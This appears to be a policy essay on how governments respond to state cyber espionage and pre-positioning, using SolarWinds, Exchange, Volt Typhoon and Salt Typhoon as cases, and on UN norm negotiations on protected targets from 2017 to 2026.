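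Official reactions suggest an unwritten rule that governments tolerate spying on selected targets but object when spies break into far more systems than they need, act recklessly or gain access useful for sabotage. This rule describes American conduct fairly well, but not that of the Czech Republic or China.

### SolarWinds

In 2020 hackers hid a back door in an official update to Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring networks, and customers installed the update. FireEye discovered the operation that December, after the hackers had broken into its own network. EuRepoC (2024), a European database of cyber incidents, lists nine US agencies, six EU institutions and about 100 companies among the victims. The hackers copied emails and other data but are not known to have disrupted anything.

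In January 2021 four American agencies described the hack as "an intelligence gathering effort", which made it awkward to punish. According to The Dispatch, the same Russian service had apparently hacked unclassified email at the White House and the State and Defense Departments in 2014 and 2015, and the Obama administration did not retaliate because it considered this traditional espionage.

President Biden retaliated on 15 April. The White House blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for the hack and said that it had enabled the SVR to "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems. The United States expelled ten people from the Russian mission in Washington, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks' dealings in Russian government debt. These measures were also a response to election interference and other Russian actions,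 so it is hard to say how much of the retaliation was for SolarWinds.

The announcement refers to Russian actions against American "sovereignty and interests", but it does not say that the hack violated sovereignty, any other rule of international law or a UN norm. Its objections are to the scope of the operation and the cost to private companies. Just Security's *SolarWinds*, by the lawyer Kristen Eichensehr, collected the other reasons that officials gave that day, which included the danger to the software supply chain, Russia's record of disruptive operations and the theft of FireEye's tools for testing its customers' defences. One official said that an intruder can move from espionage to disruption "at the blink of an eye". Nobody explained which of these reasons were essential, so other governments could not tell what they would have to avoid.

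The United States could have cited norm (i), under which states should protect the supply chain and seek to prevent harmful hidden functions. A back door in a software update closely fits that description. American officials may not have mentioned the norm because citing it would also have embarrassed them. Files leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that the NSA altered network equipment on its way to foreign customers.

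Lawyers disagreed about whether Washington could have gone further and called the hack illegal. Eichensehr (2022), in *Not Illegal*, argues that it probably didn't violate existing international law, and that the United States had good reason not to call it illegal. Coco, Dias and van Benthem (2022), in *Illegal*, take the opposite view in the same journal. Their conclusion follows if every unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty, but the American government has never accepted that premise.

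Lonergan (2021), in *Was SolarWinds a Different Type of Cyber Espionage?*, questioned the objection to the operation's scale. The back door reached thousands of networks, but the hackers seem to have wanted specific information from relatively few, which would make the operation damaging but routine. EuRepoC's count of victims supports her account of the hackers' aims. But the operation exposed a much larger group, and every customer that had installed the update needed to check its network, even if the hackers had never used the back door.

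### Microsoft Exchange

The Exchange hackers also started selectively, quietly taking email from chosen organisations for much of January and February 2021, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks*. In late February, shortly before Microsoft released a patch, they began installing back doors, which other hackers could then use, on seemingly any Exchange server they could find. The White House counted about 140,000 affected servers, and the British government counted more than 250,000.

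On 19 July, the United States, Britain, the EU, NATO and others responded together. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, called the operation cyber espionage, and objected to its size and the cost of cleaning up. The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern* called it "systematic cyber sabotage". But it mentions no system that stopped working and says only that the hack was highly likely to enable large-scale espionage. The word "sabotage" seems to express the government's strong disapproval rather than describe what the hackers did.

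China dismissed the accusations as groundless. The United States did not impose sanctions on it over the Exchange operation, although it had imposed them on Russia three months earlier over a less reckless one. American prosecutors charged four people from the Chinese ministry on the day of the accusations, but for a different campaign. The severity of the response evidently depended partly on relations with the country responsible, and not only on what its spies had done.

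Beecroft (2021), in *To Condemn Chinese Hacks, Hate the Game Not Just the Players*, criticized the allies for not testing the UN norms that China had accepted. He suggested that they should have cited norm (i), on the supply chain, against the Exchange hack. He suggested norm (c), under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, for Chinese state hackers who also steal for themselves.

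Norm (i) fits Exchange less well than SolarWinds, because the hackers exploited existing flaws in Microsoft's product rather than tampering with it on its way to customers. The EU came close to citing norm (c). Its declaration, reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021), says the activities contradict the UN norms and urges China "not [to] allow its territory to be used for malicious cyber activities". This wording suited the EU, which had traced the operation to Chinese territory but had not said that the Chinese state ordered it. Britain also asked China to reaffirm its 2015 promises on commercial theft.

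### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and American agencies disclosed that a Chinese group had entered infrastructure in the United States, including on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. The fullest official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024 by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with the NSA, the FBI and others. Most of the known victims were in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. Some were small organisations with little security. In some networks the hackers had kept their access for at least five years.

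They took little except passwords and information that would help them return. In one case they reached a control system, which operates physical equipment, and could have reached a second. The agencies concluded "with high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), from the US Transportation Security Administration, described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage to pre-positioning.

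Nobody lost power or water, and the agencies' advisory did not accuse China of breaching any UN norm. Norm (f) was the obvious one to cite, but it covers only activity that damages or impairs critical infrastructure, and it is disputed whether dormant access does either.

The two governments discussed the matter privately in Geneva in December 2024. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, says the Chinese officials' remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". The Americans took them as an admission and as a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) identifies the main speaker as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry. In public, Chinese agencies had claimed for much of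 2024 that American intelligence had invented the affair.

If the Americans understood Wang correctly, China was already getting some use out of its access as a threat, without switching anything off. Unlike ordinary spying, which loses most of its value when the victim discovers it, a threat has an effect only once the other side knows about it.

Volt Typhoon kept operating after it was exposed. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of hacked routers the group used to hide its traffic. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports that the group then built a replacement. Researchers traced a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks, and DiMolfetta's sources said it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

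### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024, American officials and journalists revealed that another Chinese group had hacked telephone and internet companies, including AT&T and Verizon. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims. The hackers copied records of who had called whom, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and obtained information about court-ordered wiretaps. Their reported targets included the phones of Donald Trump and his running mate, J. D. Vance.

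Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links Salt Typhoon to China's Ministry of State Security. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company for its part in the hacking. But American officials called the operation espionage, and in Geneva they concentrated on Volt Typhoon. SecurityWeek explains that the United States regarded Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation, while Salt Typhoon resembled what the United States did to its own adversaries.

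Trump has since said openly that the US hacks China too. In June 2025, when a Fox News interviewer brought up China's hacking of the telecoms system, he replied, "You don't think we do that to them? We do" (The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*). After meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, he told reporters that Xi had talked about American attacks in China, and added, "We spy like hell on them too" (Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026)). Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026) noted that by this account Xi had tacitly confirmed activities that lower-ranking officials routinely deny.

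A government that regards an intrusion as normal spying will mostly try to keep the spies out, and much of the later debate in Washington has been about defence. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the government was warned four years ago that weaknesses in telecoms networks had created a "perilous" situation. In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary security standards for telecoms companies (Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

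A House investigation also found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and data-centre space in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one carrier's network had appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Chinese experts quoted in *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) replied that the accusation misunderstood how global communications work. They have a point about the routes, because internet traffic commonly crosses several companies' networks and a carrier can appear in a route without knowing anything about the hackers who used it.

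### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

The table compares the four operations with the 2015 theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and with a Czech case from 2025.

| Operation | Networks entered | Public response | Norm or pledge invoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2015 | One agency's | No sanctions announced | None |
| SolarWinds | Thousands exposed, far fewer robbed | Sanctions and expulsions | None by the United States |
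| Exchange | Hundreds of thousands of servers | Joint condemnation | EU: UN norms in general; Britain: pledges on commercial theft |
| Volt Typhoon | Selected utilities and other infrastructure | Warnings and disruption of hacked routers | None in the agencies' advisory |
| Salt Typhoon | Several telecoms companies | Sanctions on a Chinese company | None by the Treasury |
| Czech foreign ministry | One unclassified network | Public condemnation | UN norms in general |

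The American reactions make more sense if "scale" means the number of networks spies endanger, not the amount of data they take. The OPM thieves took millions of people's files, but from one agency that was an obvious target for foreign intelligence. The SolarWinds and Exchange hacks forced thousands of uninvolved companies to pay for repairs. Salt Typhoon falls somewhere in between, because the hackers took ordinary customers' records in bulk but seem to have been most interested in a small number of officials, and the American response was correspondingly mixed.

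The Czech case is an exception. On 28 May 2025, the Czech government announced that APT31, a Chinese group it linked to the Ministry of State Security, had been inside an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. Foreign ministries are among the most traditional intelligence targets, and the government reported no sabotage or damage to bystanders. It still strongly condemned the campaign and called on China to respect the UN norms. The EU and NATO expressed support, and China denied the accusation.

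The Czech government stressed that it had designated the hacked ministry as critical infrastructure. It was entitled to do so, but the designation does not make copying the ministry's files a breach of norm (f). The government also could not easily have called the intrusion illegal, because it holds that a cyber operation violates sovereignty only if it causes some harm or effect. Its statement therefore held China to a stricter standard than the text of the eleven norms.

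An earlier example is the EU's 2021 declaration, which covered the Exchange hack as well as APT31 and another group that had targeted government institutions and political organisations for espionage and intellectual property theft. The EU denounced all of this as contrary to the UN norms. European governments thus seem more willing than Washington to describe targeted spying as irresponsible. They may have less to lose by doing so, since most have much smaller intelligence services. Their statements do not change the text of the 2015 report, but if enough governments repeat them, "the UN norms" may come to mean a general expectation that includes some limits on spying.

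China objects to targeted collection as well. In 2022 its cybersecurity authorities accused the NSA of stealing data from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They also said the NSA had entered Chinese telecoms networks and looked up people in sensitive positions, which closely resembles what Salt Typhoon did in the United States. Both would be legitimate under the American distinction between security and commercial espionage.

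In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time for communications, finance and power supply. It claimed that the Americans had stolen data and tried to prepare the means to disable a precision timing system. Washington makes essentially the same accusation about Volt Typhoon. Western governments blame the ministry for the Microsoft Exchange hack, so its account needs independent support. But China has adopted the idea that preparing sabotage is worse than stealing secrets, though it denounces both.

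### Why pre-positioning looks like spying

Spies and saboteurs leave much the same traces inside a network, and the victim cannot see the intruder's orders, which can also change. An intelligence service might break into a telephone company's network to listen to calls and then, during a crisis, use the same access to shut the network down.

The American judgement about Volt Typhoon therefore depends on circumstantial evidence. A small water company has few secrets worth five years of effort. The hackers repeatedly refreshed their stolen passwords but did little else, and they moved towards equipment that controls physical processes. Each of these facts could have another explanation. A utility that supplies a military base may learn when the base gets busier, and a patient intelligence service may want to keep access it has no immediate use for.

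Some of the group's activity also looks like intelligence collection. SecurityWeek reports that the group spent 300 days inside the American electric grid in 2023. The victim was a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The security firm Dragos found that the hackers had copied data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid. Such data can help someone understand the grid or disable it.

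Pre-positioning is still the better explanation of the campaign as a whole. It accounts for the unimportant victims, the small amount of stolen data and the interest in control systems, each of which is harder to explain as espionage. The remarks in Geneva also support this explanation, though the public knows them only through press reports of what American officials thought they had heard.

The uncertainty matters less to the company than to its government, because engineers have to remove the intruder in either case. A government that mistakes spying for preparation for war may retaliate against something it does itself. If it mistakes preparation for war for spying, it may leave an adversary able to cut off its water. Lonergan wrote about SolarWinds that better defence and counterintelligence are the remedies for spying, while threats of retaliation are meant to deter disruption, so officials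 who confuse the two may choose the wrong tools.

*Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, defines pre-positioning as the covert placement of malware that "signals potential future disruption or coercion". A definition that requires malware would miss much of the best-known case, Volt Typhoon, which rarely used malware once it was inside a network. According to CISA, it relied mainly on real users' accounts and on tools that were already there.

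### Interface's red flags

*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), by Sven Herpig of the Berlin think tank interface, offers the most detailed criteria. Herpig consulted a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers. He lists seven "red flags" for operations outside armed conflict, which states should avoid and which should bring a firm response from the victim. They include causing injury, interfering in elections and losing control of an operation. The fifth is placing malware or keeping access in civilian infrastructure for later disruption.

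Herpig concedes that it is often impossible to know whether disruption is the goal, so he suggests looking at three things a victim can observe: the target, the tools and how long the intruder has had access. An intrusion into a water utility suggests an interest in essential services, and he considers operations against electricity grid networks "inherently irresponsible". Malware designed for industrial equipment, or built so that its operators can easily add a data-wiping function, indicates a plan to disrupt. Long-standing access creates tension and gives other hackers a chance to find and use it.

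The target is the most useful of the three kinds of evidence. A government can tell where an intruder was without knowing his intent, and his superiors can tell their hackers in advance which targets to avoid. Tools are good evidence when they are specialised, but they would have revealed little about Volt Typhoon. The length of an intrusion is weak evidence of intent because spies also want long access, although Herpig is right that such access is dangerous whatever its purpose. He includes the Volt Typhoon campaign among his examples and asserts that disruption is the only possible goal, which is too certain given his own warning about hidden intentions.

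His treatment of the grid goes well beyond norm (f), because it would make an intrusion into a grid network irresponsible even if the hacker only copied the plans. In effect, it puts a small area off limits to spies, and that rule is easier to apply than a test of purpose. But intelligence services would have to give up information about a rival's grid that they can now collect.

Herpig would still allow a great deal of espionage. He treats hacking political figures for information as normal, but not publishing stolen documents to influence an election. He thinks intrusions into defence contractors, military academies and research institutions usually serve intelligence purposes. In one of his examples, a spy uses malware to copy a foreign leader's medical records, which would be intrusive but would not necessarily require a firm response. He adds that an operation can be irresponsible even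 if it raises no red flag.

The group paid particular attention to Chinese campaigns, and the German foreign ministry supported the project, so Beijing might well distrust the result. But Herpig also applies the fifth flag to the United States, citing the reported placement of American malware in Russia's power grid for use if Russia interfered in elections.

### Lewis's norm against planting malware

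Herpig wants governments to establish limits by responding consistently. In his RUSI article, Lewis proposes that they use the UN to discuss a written norm against placing malware on another country's infrastructure in peacetime "for later use in disrupting operations".

Lewis would support the norm with exchanges of information about offensive capabilities. Because governments guard the details, they could begin with indirect information, such as the size of their cyber forces, their military doctrine and their budgets in general terms. This would not reveal whether a particular program is installed in a particular power station. Lewis accepts that governments would often break the norm, as they break existing ones, but thinks norms provide a framework for long-term stability.

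The table applies both proposals to six acts in peacetime. It follows Lewis's wording literally.

| Act | Interface's red flags | Lewis's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a foreign ministry's email | Tolerated | Permitted |
| Stealing designs from a defence contractor | Usually tolerated | Permitted |
| Copying plans from a power grid's network | Irresponsible | Permitted |
| Keeping a stolen password to a waterworks for later sabotage | Irresponsible | Permitted, as no malware is involved |
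| Hiding a program in a hospital's network that can wipe its computers on command | Irresponsible | Forbidden |
| Installing back doors on every email server within reach | Irresponsible, for loss of control | Permitted unless meant for later disruption of infrastructure |

Lewis's norm would thus barely restrict espionage, which should make it easier for intelligence services to accept. It would also not cover the method that Volt Typhoon mostly used. Lewis could fix this by replacing "placing malware" with "keeping access". But then only the clause about later disruption would distinguish saboteurs from the many spies who keep access to foreign infrastructure, and a government could claim that any intruder was only there to collect information. The US–China pledge on commercial theft had the same problem.

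Neither proposal treats operations like SolarWinds as a separate problem, though Herpig's flag for loss of control covers supply-chain intrusions that compromise far more systems than the spies need. Lonergan suggested in 2021 that the United States pursue measures to limit large-scale targeting of the supply chain, and added that it would have to give up such operations itself. Such a limit would depend on how many networks an operation endangers, which investigators can at least estimate, and it would allow spies to enter the same organisations one at a time.

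## Attempts to protect more targets at the UN, 2017 to 2026

Herpig and Lewis want to expand the list of acts that states should avoid in peacetime. UN diplomats have put more effort into naming targets to protect. Since 2017 they have written about hospitals, elections, undersea cables, aid organisations, data centres and AI systems, but they have not agreed on a twelfth norm. Nearly everything they have written about these targets concerns damage and disruption, and the norms still do not cover spying on them.

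### Designation at home and naming at the UN

A government can bring a target under norm (f) without any other state's consent by designating it as critical infrastructure. On 6 January 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security did this for election infrastructure, including voter databases, voting machines and polling places. It left out political parties and campaigns, whose emails Russian hackers had stolen the year before. The norm's text stayed the same, but the United States could now say that a foreign state that deliberately wiped a voter database had damaged critical infrastructure.

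Both OEWGs affirmed that each state has the right to decide which infrastructure it designates as critical. The first did so in its report of March 2021, and the second in two paragraphs of the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). Designation also matters for norms (g) and (h), on protecting critical infrastructure and helping other states defend theirs.

Designation has limits, however. The sixth GGE wrote in its 2021 report that each state decides what is critical "within its jurisdiction". A country therefore cannot designate foreign servers that hold its hospitals' records, and no country has jurisdiction over the whole length of a cable that crosses an ocean. Foreign hackers may also not know what a government has designated, since no norm requires governments to publish their lists.

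States can also name a target in a UN text, and the effect depends on where they name it. Naming it in the section on threats only expresses concern. Naming it in the guidance on norm (f) gives an example of what governments may designate as critical infrastructure, which makes it harder for an attacker to claim that, say, a hospital was an acceptable target. A new norm could protect the target in every country, even where the government had not designated it. All the targets that states have added since 2015 appear in threat sections or guidance, and none has its own norm.

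### The failed GGE of 2017

The fifth GGE, which had 25 members and a German chairman, Karsten Geier, ended in June 2017 without a report. Its members fell out over international law, as their predecessors nearly had in 2015. The United States wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence, the laws of war and the rules on countermeasures apply online. Cuba objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and let states treat a cyberattack as an armed attack. Michele Markoff, again the American expert, said publicly that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act online without limits.

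By most accounts the experts were much closer to agreement on norms, but the consensus rule prevented them from publishing that part alone. When states reaffirmed the earlier GGE reports in 2025, their list included no report between those of 2015 and 2021.

In December 2018, the General Assembly set up the first OEWG, sponsored by Russia, and the sixth GGE, sponsored by the United States. Both reached consensus in 2021. The GGE recorded that the laws of war apply only in armed conflict and that recalling their principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. This statement partly met Cuba's objection and removed an obstacle to detailed guidance on all eleven norms.

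### The internet's public core

People outside the UN were also drafting norms. Two think tanks launched the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace in February 2017, with Dutch government support. Its members included former officials, engineers and researchers. That November, the commission proposed that neither states nor anyone else should intentionally and substantially damage the "general availability or integrity" of the internet's public core. This core consists of the systems that direct traffic, assign names and numbers, and verify identities, and the cables that carry the data. Dennis Broeders, a co-author of *Shades of Grey*, had developed the idea of a public core in a 2015 study for a Dutch government advisory council.

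Security engineers try to protect the availability, integrity and confidentiality of data and systems. A hacker who locks a bank out of its accounts attacks their availability, one who changes the balances attacks their integrity, and one who only reads them breaches their confidentiality. The commission's norm covers only availability and integrity, so an intelligence service can tap an undersea cable and copy the traffic without violating the norm, as long as the traffic still arrives unaltered. Edward Snowden's files had shown that Britain and the United States did this on a large scale, so both governments would have been unlikely to support a norm protecting the confidentiality of the core.

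The commission added norms in 2018, including one against disrupting elections and one against tampering with digital products before they reach customers. It explained in its commentary on tampering that a state could still intercept and alter a small number of devices for espionage. UN texts seldom state such an exception.

The Netherlands promoted the public core at the UN. Both 2021 reports mention the general availability or integrity of the internet as a concern, and the GGE report also gives it as an example of critical infrastructure that serves several countries. Neither report turned the commission's proposal into a separate norm.

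### Carnegie's proposal on financial data

In March 2017, Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, proposed a norm for the G20. A state would not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms, wherever they are. It would also respond promptly to other states' requests for help in stopping such activity.

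The proposal would apply more widely than norm (f) in some respects. It is not limited to acts that already violate international law, and it does not depend on national lists or on an interruption of services to the public. A hacker who secretly changed a bank's records would breach it even if every cash machine kept working, but one who only copied the records would not.

Governments have good reason to accept a norm against altering financial data. Banks around the world hold claims on one another, so if they could no longer trust their records, the damage might reach the attacker's own economy. Some restraint already seems to exist. According to press reports, the Bush administration considered a cyberattack on Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but decided against it, partly for fear of wider financial harm. In 2013, President Obama's review group on surveillance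 recommended that governments not change the amounts in financial accounts.

Reading the data doesn't carry the same risk, and states value what they learn from it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tracked terrorists' money using records from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. It got those records by subpoena, but intelligence services also want financial data they can't get through a court order, for example to find companies that evade sanctions. In April 2017, a month after Carnegie's proposal appeared, hackers published files suggesting that the NSA had broken into a Middle Eastern company that connects banks to SWIFT. The United States already favoured the restraint that a ban on altering data required, but a ban on reading it would have meant giving up something the country was apparently doing.

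That choice made the proposal easier to accept, but it left the danger of pre-positioning, since a spy who can read the balances may also be able to change them. A shared interest in a stable financial system also does not restrain a government with little stake in it. In 2016, thieves used fraudulent payment messages to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and American prosecutors later blamed hackers working for North Korea.

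G20 finance ministers warned in March 2017 that malicious use of digital technology could endanger financial stability, but they did not adopt Carnegie's text. The 2021 UN reports instead listed finance as another example of critical infrastructure.

A broader coalition accepted some limits on spying in November 2018, when France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. Dozens of governments and hundreds of companies endorsed its principles, which cover the public core of the internet, elections and the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Russia and China did not join. The Paris Call shows that governments can list commercial espionage alongside attacks on infrastructure, at least when they do not need everyone's agreement.

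### Health care and the guidance of 2021

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a cyberattack on the university hospital in Brno, Czech Republic, forced doctors to postpone operations and send patients elsewhere. Health care quickly became the easiest sector for diplomats to agree on. The first OEWG listed medical facilities as an example of critical infrastructure, and the sixth GGE gave them particular attention in its guidance on norm (f).

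The GGE's other examples were energy, power generation, water and sanitation, education, commercial and financial services, transport, telecommunications, and electoral processes. It added that governments could still designate other sectors, and that it did not condone malicious activity against anything not on the list. This answered Paul Meyer's 2015 worry that listing particular constraints might make everything else look permissible.

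Most of the guidance deals with what governments should do at home and how they should cooperate:

| Norm | What the 2021 guidance adds |
|---|---|
| (f), against damaging critical infrastructure | States should subject operations that may affect another state's infrastructure or essential services to "comprehensive review and oversight" |
| (g), on protecting one's own infrastructure | Countries that host infrastructure used by their neighbours could work with its owners across borders |
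| (h), on requests for help | A state should offer the help it reasonably can, but nobody expects it to guarantee a result |

The advice on norm (f) could be useful even before any damage occurs. Suppose an intelligence service wants to enter a foreign hospital's network to look for one patient's records. A reviewer who followed the advice would have to ask whether the operation might accidentally interrupt treatment. The service might then use a safer method or call off the operation, even if no rule forbade reading the records.

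In July 2020, Britain, the United States and Canada accused hackers from Russian intelligence of targeting organisations that were developing COVID-19 vaccines, probably to steal their research. Russia denied it. The laboratories could carry on working, so the alleged theft did not meet norm (f)'s condition of damage or impairment. In its report ten months later, the GGE wrote about protecting medical infrastructure but did not mention the theft of medical research in its guidance on norm (f). If states would not restrict such spying during a pandemic, they were unlikely to restrict it for less sympathetic targets.

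The GGE did mention confidentiality in its guidance on norm (i), which covers the supply chain. It said states can consider national measures against exploiting software flaws that may compromise the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of systems, including critical infrastructure. Taken literally, this covers a spy who enters a power company's systems through a flaw and copies its plans. But the guidance only suggests what governments might put into national law, and they could follow it by prosecuting criminals while exempting their own intelligence services.

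The guidance on norm (e) has a similar gap. The experts wrote that "arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance" may have particularly negative effects on human rights. They criticised one form of intelligence collection in a consensus text, but the qualifier "arbitrary or unlawful" lets each government regard its own surveillance as lawful.

### What the second OEWG added by 2025

The second OEWG, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. In one respect, its text on critical infrastructure was less specific than the year before, when states had named health care, shipping, aviation, finance, energy and water. In the final report, they expressed concern only about incidents that target "specific sectors" and repeated that each state decides which infrastructure to designate as critical.

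Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that Russia opposed the list, arguing that it could imply a single approach for every country. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), El Salvador regretted the deletion because states had already agreed on those sectors. The practical loss is small because the final report reaffirms the 2024 report, which contains the list. Hospitals, for example, are no less protected than before. But the episode shows how easily one state can remove even a list of examples from a text that needs every state's consent.

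States did name other targets in paragraph 19, where they continued to stress the need to secure undersea cables and satellite networks against activity that could cause "significant damage or disruption" to telecommunications. Like the Global Commission's norm, this concern doesn't seem to cover tapping a cable without interrupting it.

Paragraph 21, on international and humanitarian organisations, comes closer than the others to covering data theft, because states worried that hackers might "undermine trust" in these organisations as well as disrupt their work. In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross discovered that intruders had accessed data on more than 515,000 people, many of whom had lost contact with their families in wars or disasters. A refugee who fears that a hostile government will read her file may decide not to ask for help. But states put the paragraph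 in the section on threats, and did not write that intelligence services should leave such files alone.

Paragraph 20 covers data centres, cloud computing services, industrial controls, mobile networks, routers and several other technologies. States expressed concern that these are "increasingly vulnerable to malicious ICT activity which may have widespread consequences", but did not call them critical infrastructure. According to Digital Watch, Britain, Canada, Malaysia, Qatar and Fiji wanted to name specific kinds of infrastructure, while Russia, the United States and Israel tried to shorten or remove the references.

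Paragraph 26, on new technologies, mainly describes AI as an aid to attackers, for instance in generating malware. In the one sentence about protecting AI, states "underscored the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems" and of the data used to train AI models. The sentence does not specify who should protect the systems and data or from whom. It does not mention model weights or the companies that own them, and it includes no call for states to refrain from any act.

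The table gives the strongest wording that each target has received in these UN texts.

| Target | Status | What states want to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Example of critical infrastructure under norm (f) | Harm to medical services and facilities |
| Elections | Example of critical infrastructure under norm (f) | Interference with electoral processes |
| The internet's technical core | Example of critical infrastructure under norm (f) | Loss of general availability or integrity |
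| Undersea cables | Concern | Damage or disruption |
| International and humanitarian organisations | Concern | Disruption of their work and loss of trust in it |
| Data centres and cloud services | Concern | Malicious activity with widespread consequences |
| AI systems and training data | Concern | Unspecified threats to safety and security |

A target in the lower half of the table can still fall under norm (f) if a government designates it as critical infrastructure. A state may, for example, designate the data centres on its own territory. Without that designation, the owner of a data centre can quote a sentence from the UN text, but a foreign state that attacked the data centre would not break any norm in that text.

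The United States also raised the danger of pre-positioned malware in critical infrastructure. Digital Watch says the issue was left out of the final report for lack of consensus, but doesn't say which states objected. The omission leaves the debate over dormant access unresolved. It also suggests that some states would resist Lewis's proposed norm against planting malware, since states could not even agree to list the practice as a threat.

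States did agree on a passage about commercial intrusion tools, or spyware, which governments buy mainly to read other people's messages and files. They expressed concern about the growing market but added that such tools "could be used in a manner consistent with international law". That wording suits governments that want to restrict irresponsible sellers but keep buying the tools themselves. Russia had questioned whether using the tools for unauthorised access could ever be lawful, and it proposed deleting references to lawful use. Applied consistently, its argument would also condemn a great deal of Russian hacking, but in the negotiations it served to challenge a text that Western governments wanted.

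### New norms or the old ones

States adopted no new norms in the 2025 report. They repeated the 2015 sentence that allows for additional norms, noted that they were still discussing several proposals, and suggested that the Global Mechanism could continue this discussion. But the two recommendations in the norms section are only that states keep discussing norms in general and finish a voluntary checklist for applying existing ones. Negotiators removed an earlier draft's recommendation to compile and circulate the proposals for new norms.

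South Korea, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands wanted to concentrate on the existing eleven norms. The Pacific island states warned against adding new ones without consensus or a clear study of what was missing. Israel went further in its closing statement and argued that states must first reach a common understanding of existing international law. These governments can point to poor compliance with the existing norms. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid. If a major power ignores the norm against attacking critical infrastructure, a new one about data centres may not help much.

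Russia, China, Iran and eight other states complained jointly of an imbalance between applying voluntary norms and developing new ones, including binding obligations. The OEWG's mandate supported them, since the General Assembly had asked the group to develop the norms further "as a priority". Russia also called again for a treaty on information security. Western governments are wary of opening the list of norms to any changes because they fear that such a treaty would legitimise censorship. Singapore took a middle position, arguing that states should apply the existing norms and learn from that experience which new ones they need.

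The dispute makes protection for a new target less likely than one would expect from the number of proposals. Russia wants new rules, but it opposed the list of sectors and complained in its closing statement about attempts to "split" the agenda into topics such as AI and undersea cables. Canada wanted to name particular kinds of infrastructure but was wary of new norms. A norm protecting a single new target would therefore need support both from states that want general rules and from states that want no further rules yet.

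In September 2020, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a Global Initiative on Data Security that would deal with spying directly. It asks states to oppose damaging or stealing important data from other countries' critical infrastructure, and it opposes mass surveillance of other states. Under such a norm, a hacker who copied an electricity company's network plans could be in breach even if he damaged nothing, if the plans counted as "important data". China reminded the OEWG of the initiative in July 2025.

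The text shows that a major power can put data theft into a proposed norm, so its usual omission is a political choice rather than a drafting problem. But Western governments have little reason to trust the offer, because they blame Chinese intelligence for Salt Typhoon, which took the kind of data that the initiative would protect. China could also promote the text with little risk, because the United States was very unlikely to accept it, and could meanwhile use it to criticise American surveillance.

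### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The Global Mechanism meets for two weeks a year, one for a plenary session and one for two thematic groups, and holds a review conference every five years. It takes all decisions by consensus. Companies and other outside organisations may attend and speak if no state objects to their accreditation, but they cannot take part in decisions.

Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that Iran and Russia asked for changes to the proposed agenda, and that delegates left the Global Mechanism's March 2026 session without agreeing on the agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, saw the session as a first test of whether consensus would lead to progress or paralysis.

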